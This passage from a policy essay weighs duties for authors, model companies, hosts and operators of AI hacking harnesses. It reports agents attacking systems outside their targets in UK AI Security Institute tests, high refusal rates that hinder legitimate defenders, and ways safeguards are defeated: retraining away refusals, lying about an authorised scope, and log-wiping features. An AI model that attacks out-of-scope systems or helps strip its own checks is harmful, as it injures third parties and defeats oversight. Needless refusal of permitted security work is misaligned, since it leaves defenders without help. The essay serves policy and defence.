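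GitHub then tried to clarify its rules. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, Hanley (2021) distinguished "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" that supports research. SecurityWeek reported that the first draft banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Researchers could reasonably worry that this wording covered any exploit for a flaw that criminals were also using.

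After a month of public comment, GitHub adopted a more permissive version of the policy, described in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The policy explicitly allows dual-use security tools and assumes that their developers mean well. It forbids using the site itself in direct support of an unlawful attack, for example to deliver malware to victims or send commands to infected machines. If abuse of a dual-use project becomes very widespread and an attack is using the copy on GitHub, the company may restrict that copy, usually by putting it behind a login. It removes the project only as a last resort, and owners can appeal.

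Under these rules a security harness will normally stay online even after criminals have used it, as they have used HexStrike AI. An extortionist runs the harness on his own computer, so GitHub plays no part in the attack. The policy treats npm, GitHub's service for installing ready-to-run packages, as a place for using code rather than for research, so an author who offers a harness there has a weaker claim to be sharing it for study. This distinction may matter more for harnesses than for older tools.

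### How AI researchers justify release

Academic researchers now build harnesses for attack too, and have to decide whether to publish them. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines 16 papers that describe 15 prototypes. It reports that 13 of the 15 mention ethics in some form, but only one paper mentions an ethics board. Ten papers released their code in full, three printed only example prompts, and two offered the code on request. The paper on HPTSA, the harness that runs a team of hacking agents, released nothing.

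The table gives their counts of the reasons and precautions, out of 15.

| Reason or precaution | Count |
|---|---|
| The work helps defenders prepare | 9 |
| The prototype is too weak for real attacks | 3 |
| Similar tools or papers already exist | 2 |
| Attackers already use language models | 2 |
| Openness informs defenders or decision-makers | 2 |
| The test environment was sandboxed | 8 |
| The paper or tool offers help with detection or repair | 3 |
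| The model's activity should be monitored | 3 |
| Regulation could help | 3 |

Nine papers claimed to help defenders prepare, but only three gave concrete help with detecting or repairing anything. The most common precaution, a sandbox, mainly protects the researchers' computers during the experiment and does nothing for anyone after the code is public. Happe and Cito also found a paper that was inconsistent about how capable its system was. Its results section reported that the system fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks and partly succeeded in nine, while its ethics section played down the danger because the system had only five exploits.

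The researchers who withheld code wrote that the likely harm of releasing it publicly outweighed the benefits. The CyBench paper, which introduced a set of hacking tasks for AI, answered that other scientists can't check results they can't reproduce. It also cited an argument that restrictions hurt law-abiding people most, since criminals can buy similar tools on black markets.

Happe and Cito favor open publication. They argue that a general harness resembles an ordinary security tool more than an exploit for a particular flaw, so researchers can release it the same way. If agents are more dangerous because they act on their own, they say, the remedy is to keep a person in charge of risky steps. That rule is sensible for testers, but an extortionist won't follow it. Happe and Cito also wrote three of the papers in their sample, all with full code, so they were partly judging their own practice.

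### A statement the licence can't enforce

Some authors publish their code with a statement about who should use it. KL3FT3Z, who maintains an open-source benchmark that measures how well language models answer questions about hacking, did so in 2026. *Red Team AI Benchmark v1.9.0* explains that a security researcher had used the benchmark as intended, to compare 30 models and argue for better defences. But some people who publish models with the safeguards removed had begun to advertise their models' high scores, and someone else had copied the benchmark into a closed-source attack toolkit.

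The new version includes a statement that it should be used in "authorized red team labs", commercial security assessments, research and education. The licence is still MIT, so the statement isn't binding. The maintainer acknowledges this and hopes the profession will enforce the statement through hiring, peer review and conference invitations.

That might work on the researcher who wants to speak at a conference. It won't work on an anonymous toolkit seller, who complies with the licence as long as he keeps the copyright notice. Even under a stricter licence, the maintainer would have to find the seller and sue him. The statement is still worth including in a README because it tells honest users what the author intended and may serve as evidence of good faith.

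### What is different about a harness

Older attack tools mostly saved labour. Attackers still had to choose the right tool, understand its output and work out what to do when it failed, and Litvak's finding about complex tools suggests that many couldn't. A harness with a capable model can do much of this for them, and the model can learn how to use a complex tool from its documentation. Litvak's advice to make tools harder to use would therefore protect fewer people today.

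Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack-simulation team, writes in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that a few years ago, less experienced attackers who read about a new technique had to set up a lab, fix their mistakes and practise, which gave defenders time. AI models now shorten that delay, and they may have learned the technique from the researcher's own blog post. Fussell used to think that the benefits of sharing usually outweighed the harm, but he is no longer sure that this will last. He expects the most advanced work to move into private groups. Newcomers would then find it harder to learn, and companies that build detection rules from public research would have to pay for access or build relationships with people in those groups.

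A harness also improves, without further work by its author, whenever its operator connects a better model, as the Codex harness did on penetration-testing tasks. A Metasploit exploit, by contrast, becomes less useful as people install the patch. Mosk cites a test of writing working exploits, on which GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview 57.2. An author who checked her harness in 2025 and concluded that it was too weak for real attacks may have been right then and wrong a year later, even though the code had not changed. Happe and Cito's sample includes three prototypes whose developers gave this excuse.

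AI companies can limit this by refusing dangerous requests or restricting their best models to vetted users. But Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) warns that open-source models are also getting very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and an operator can run these models without anyone's permission.

Studying published code may help defenders less with harnesses than it did with Mimikatz. Antivirus software can recognise Mimikatz because it runs on the victim's computer and its code stays much the same. A harness usually runs on the attacker's computer, and the model may choose different commands each time. Defenders can still look for the ordinary scanners and exploits it launches and study its typical behaviour, such as trying many approaches very quickly. They can also run the harness against their own networks, which is probably the best argument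 for giving them access to it.

Better models also weaken the case against publishing. If an ordinary coding harness can carry out most of an attack, withholding a specialised one keeps little from an extortionist. A published harness can therefore become more dangerous each year while its publication accounts for less of the danger. An author deciding whether to release one should ask what it adds to a general harness running the best model criminals can get, and should ask again when that model changes. A better planner may soon add little, but a feature that hides the operator's tracks or removes a model's refusals could add much more.

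## Which duties would work, and on whom

An author who decides to publish a harness can still take precautions, and lawmakers could make some of them compulsory. Each possible duty can be judged by how much it would burden a volunteer who earns nothing from the code, how much it would help an honest operator such as the hobbyist or the penetration tester, and whether it would still have any effect after a hostile operator forks the harness and removes the safeguards.

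Most duties on authors fail this fork test, so nobody should defend them as measures against crime. They may still be worth having, because a harness's default settings protect people in much the same way that a childproof cap protects children, even though the cap doesn't stop a poisoner.

### What authors could do

Documentation is the easiest duty to meet. An author could probably list the harness's tools, default permissions and known failures in a day, though she would have to update the list as the code changed. The list would most help a company that builds a hiring system on an open-source harness, because the AI Act usually doesn't oblige the author to help it. She can't describe how the harness behaves with models she has never tried, so a sensible duty would cover only those she has tested.

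Safe defaults and least access would do more good. Under least access, the harness starts with only the permissions a task needs, and the operator deliberately adds any others. This protects experts as well as hobbyists who never open the settings. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company uses default settings to steer security professionals away from giving its Codex harness full access. In the mode OpenAI recommends, software reviews any action that needs extra permissions and can block one that seems likely to be destructive.

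A harness can also ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible, such as deleting files or sending money. Choosing when to ask is difficult, because someone who approves forty requests a day will probably stop reading them. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose writing a version of this duty into statute, as a list of transactions that no agent may conclude, or that need extra safeguards, such as selling a company's core assets or making a commitment above €1 million. Nobody could remove this limit by forking and editing the harness, because it would be in contract law.

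Logging takes few resources if the harness records only its tool calls, their results and the user's approvals. Hacker and Holweg doubt that recording every step of an agent's decisions is sustainable, given the storage and energy it would take. Since logs can contain private emails, they should normally stay on the operator's computer.

Handling security flaws is a much heavier burden because the work never ends. A volunteer who promises to fix every reported flaw has taken on an unpaid job, so a more realistic minimum duty is to provide a contact address for reports.

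Staged or vetted release is the main author duty that can pass the fork test, because an extortionist can't fork code he doesn't have. The author gives the harness to a few people first, or only to people whose identity she has checked. But she would have to do the checking herself, and the protection lasts only until somebody leaks a copy. An open-source licence would also let every recipient share the code.

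| Duty on the author | Cost to a volunteer | Value to an honest operator | After a hostile fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Low, with regular updates | Moderate, but high for a company building on the code | Doesn't hinder the criminal, who can read it too |
| Safe defaults | Low to moderate | High, especially for beginners | Gone |
| Least access | Moderate | High | Gone |
| Confirmation before irreversible acts | Moderate | High if requests are rare | Gone |
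| Logs | Low | High for testers and companies | Gone, or only on the criminal's computer |
| Declared scope of targets | Moderate | High for testers, low for others | Gone, and he can lie without forking |
| Handling security flaws | High and permanent | High | Criminals get the fixes too |
| Staged or vetted release | Very high | Mostly negative, since it excludes many people | Holds until the first leak |

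Safe defaults, least access and confirmation offer the most benefit for the burden they impose. Fining volunteers would be a poor way to enforce these safeguards, because they might stop publishing. A foundation or a marketplace for harnesses could instead require the safeguards before it lists a project.

### A declared scope, worked through

A declared scope is a list of the systems that an operator may attack. OpenAI advises users of its security models to specify which systems and actions are authorised, and to enforce those limits through permission settings. In a free penetration-testing harness, the duty might work like this:

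1. Before the first scan, the tester enters the hospital's network addresses, the dates of the test and the name of the person who authorised it.
2. The harness starts its tools in a sandbox that can connect only to those addresses, while the harness itself contacts the model from outside.
3. If the model tries to reach another machine, the connection fails and the harness reports that the target is out of scope.
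4. The tester can add an address, but the agent can't. The harness records the change.

The network settings have to enforce the list, because an instruction in the prompt is too weak. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July incident, telling the model that its target was a real outsider did not make it attack less often. Checking the text of each tool call isn't enough either, since a model with a shell can write a program that makes the connection.

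A volunteer would need some days to build a feature that limits the agent to a list of approved addresses, and users would then complain when legitimate connections fail. The list can also be wrong. If a hospital agrees to a test but its website shares an address with other customers of a hosting company, the harness could let the agent reach systems whose owners never agreed.

An enforced scope would still benefit honest testers greatly. It would probably have prevented most of the attacks on outsiders in the Institute's July tests.

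The extortionist can enter the hospital's addresses and make up the name of the person who authorised the test, so he doesn't need to fork the harness. The false entry might be useful evidence at his trial if he keeps it.

A model is unlikely to detect a user's false claim to be an authorised tester. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that agents cannot reliably verify a tester's authorisation. They gave eight models hacking tasks built around real websites in government, healthcare, power and transport, and six of the models refused 5% of the tasks or fewer. A model examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of these tasks, although it had refused every harmless practice page that appeared under a real site's address. The researchers attribute this to models relying too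 heavily on addresses. Newer models may do better, but they still can't see a contract between a tester and a hospital.

Jones and colleagues propose that agents always refuse to attack targets in those four fields, always accept obvious practice targets, and decide other cases from context. Under the first part of this rule, agents would refuse even a tester who has the hospital's permission, though hospitals need testing as much as other organizations do. A declared scope is therefore worth requiring in harnesses made for penetration testing, but only to prevent accidents.

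### Companies that run the models

Controls at the model company still work when someone forks the harness, as long as the operator uses the company's servers. An extortionist can delete every check in the harness, but he still has to send his prompts through an account, and the company can refuse them or close the account.

Anthropic and OpenAI combine restrictions for the general public with wider access for people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

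- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and validating reported flaws. Individuals can apply, including open-source maintainers.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. It is only for organisations, with up to 75 users each.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

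To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must confirm in its application that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, but exempts some organisations' internal work. It prohibits extortion in every tier.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of advanced hacking requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. A company can evidently withhold a lot of help from people it hasn't vetted.

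Safeguards in the models hinder honest operators. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting helps those who qualify, but an independent tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access as an individual. If she forms a one-person firm, the firm needs a credential in its own name, such as a recent public credit for finding a security flaw. Without one, it must have existed for a year and employ at least two certified testers. A newcomer with a legitimate contract to test a hospital's systems may therefore turn to a model that nobody monitors.

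Companies that sell security harnesses have a similar problem. Anthropic requires separate approval for each product or service that uses this access, and does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model. Harnesses usually let them do so, so each customer would need to obtain its own access.

Identity checks also don't reveal what a verified person will do next, and a criminal could steal a verified account. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team applicants. Both are sensible precautions. If lawmakers make vetting compulsory, they should also give rejected testers a right of appeal, because Anthropic can currently narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

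### What open-weight models change

Most of these controls disappear when the operator runs an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model on their own or rented computers. The developer doesn't see the prompts and has no user account to close.

The model's own refusals don't solve this. An attacker can undo them with a small amount of further training, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. The developer can't update the safeguards in copies already downloaded. Some models don't need retraining. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it helped with exploits and attacks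 without objection.

The best closed models are still ahead of open ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two on 70 narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. Across all its tests, AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability as of October 2026.

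Estimates of general ability vary more. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

Restricting the best closed models gives defenders a head start of perhaps half a year, which is useful if they use it to find and fix flaws, as the firms in Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

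Attackers also don't need the best model. Zhuo and colleagues argue that an agent that usually fails can still be profitable, because each attempt costs little and the attacker can try thousands of targets. The open-weight models in the older HPTSA experiment exploited nothing, but by October 2026 Epoch AI had reported that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, a small expense for an extortionist seeking a million-dollar ransom.

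Lawmakers could require developers to test a model's hacking ability before they publish its weights, since they can't recall the weights afterwards. But GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi all come from China, so a European or American rule might do little without Chinese cooperation.

### Hosts, packagers and operators

Code hosts can restrict a harness after its author has published it, but they can do little about its forks. When GitHub restricts a dual-use project, it keeps the restriction temporary where feasible and doesn't try to remove other copies. A legal duty to remove every fork would push the code to other sites and take it away from defenders who rely on GitHub.

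A better duty would build on two steps that GitHub recommends but doesn't require for potentially harmful research code: the author describes the danger in the README or the code, and gives a contact for abuse reports. Both take minutes, and with a contact, a hospital's investigators would at least know whom to write to.

Package registries, from which people install ready-to-run software, can do more for honest operators. A registry that scans new versions and quickly withdraws a malicious one, such as the compromised version of LiteLLM, protects many people who would never inspect the code. This won't stop an extortionist, who can get a harness elsewhere.

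Cloud companies resell access to models, but buying through them doesn't avoid the identity check, because Anthropic makes customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft link their cloud accounts before they apply for vetted access. Cloud companies also rent out the powerful computers that large open-weight models need. If a small criminal group has no hardware of its own, the cloud company may be the last business able to interrupt its attack. The company can keep billing records and respond quickly when a victim reports an address, as service providers did with pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, but it shouldn't have to read every customer's traffic.

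A company that packages a free harness as a product should have most of the duties in the table, including the expensive ones, because it has revenue and customers and decides which model and settings they receive. But it may lack information about the model. Hacker and Holweg point out that a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements for training data it has never seen. The AI Act's duty to cooperate doesn't extend to the model's developer, and Hacker and Holweg propose that it should.

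Operators control access, so they have the most direct means of preventing accidents. Hacker and Holweg doubt that a person can supervise an agent live when it works quickly on many tasks at once. For high-risk uses, they want a compulsory schedule that sets how often someone reviews the agent's work, what the review covers and how the reviewer records the results. At the company that ranks job applicants, a manager might check a sample of rejected candidates every week and note which decisions she changed. That is realistic for an employer, but the hobbyist will not have heard of such a duty, so good defaults will achieve more in her case.

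### Rival proposals

In their abstract, Hacker and Holweg call for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", the software that divides work among agents and passes information between them. In many harnesses, that software is a large part of the code. They consider special rules, similar to those for general-purpose models, for "base agents", which are general agents that many businesses build on. Whoever assembled such an agent would have to assess its risks once, which would be more efficient than making every user assess them. The rules could also cover a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops around the world, a use that isn't on any high-risk list.

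Yet they see "no major urgency" for such a reform, because most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the AI Act already regulates, and more duties would burden small firms. Open code is also harder to regulate, since a volunteer could face the same paperwork as a large company while an extortionist rewrites the orchestration software for himself. Supporters could answer that honest businesses mostly use this software unmodified, and that mistakes spread between agents in those businesses. That is a good reason to regulate companies that sell or host orchestration software, but not everyone who publishes it.

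Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build the strongest possible hacking agents and confine them to audited test ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. Developers would measure each version's ability and use the result to decide where it may run. The range would keep tamper-evident logs of every tool call. Developers would then use the agents' findings to train defensive agents that could detect and repair flaws but not attack. They would release only the defensive agents to the public.

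Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls fail because models leak and other people reproduce them, but this objection also applies to their own plan, since a confined agent could leak too. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed that even an expert organisation can fail at containment. They could reply that this shows the need for strict isolation, and that defenders benefit even if they are only a few months ahead. The plan suits laboratories that train new hacking agents, but it suits harness authors less well, because public harnesses are already in circulation and a penetration tester has to test the hospital's real network, including forgotten machines that a copy of the network would omit.

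A simpler position is that the law should punish misuse and leave harness authors alone. GitHub's policy on dual-use code comes close to this. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a related argument by Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who prefer relying on computer science to writing new rules modelled on human agents. They contend that the technical infrastructure around AI agents already constrains them, arguably more than the law has traditionally constrained human ones.

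Punishing only misuse is about right for extortionists, but it does too little to protect hobbyists because it doesn't address accidents. If an agent deletes a stranger's records while its operator is asleep, there may be no criminal to punish. OpenClaw's developers improved their harness without being required to, which defenders of this approach can cite, but in May, three months after the Dutch warning, users still had to turn on its sandbox themselves.

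### Tiers by design and marketing

A harness author's duties should depend on the type of harness. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) proposed extending the site's distinction between actively harmful and dual-use security projects to software that makes fake images and video. A law on harnesses could use three tiers.

| Harness | What places it in the tier | Duties |
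|---|---|---|
| General assistant or coding tool | Broad features and no promotion for hacking | Safe defaults, least access, confirmation, short documentation |
| Security harness | Design and promotion for authorised testing | The same, plus a declared scope, logs on by default and an abuse contact |
| Harness built to conceal misuse | Features that destroy evidence, with promotion about not getting caught | Release to vetted recipients only |

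A harness's tier shouldn't depend on its ability to hack. Ordinary coding harnesses can hack too, so a threshold based on ability would put general tools in the same tier as specialised ones and change their tier whenever a better model came out.

Evading antivirus software shouldn't be enough to put a harness in the strictest tier, because honest penetration testers do it too. But a tester needs a record of the attack for his client, so destroying the only record should count against a harness. Villager's self-erasing logs would count against it, and so would an advertisement that promised to leave no trace.

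The stricter tier should depend on a harness's design as well as its marketing, since an author can rewrite a README in minutes. If someone forks a general assistant, adds a feature that wipes its logs and advertises it to criminals, the stricter duties should fall on the forker and not on the original author. An anonymous forker will probably ignore them, but the tier would give code hosts a clear reason to remove the fork and leave the original online.
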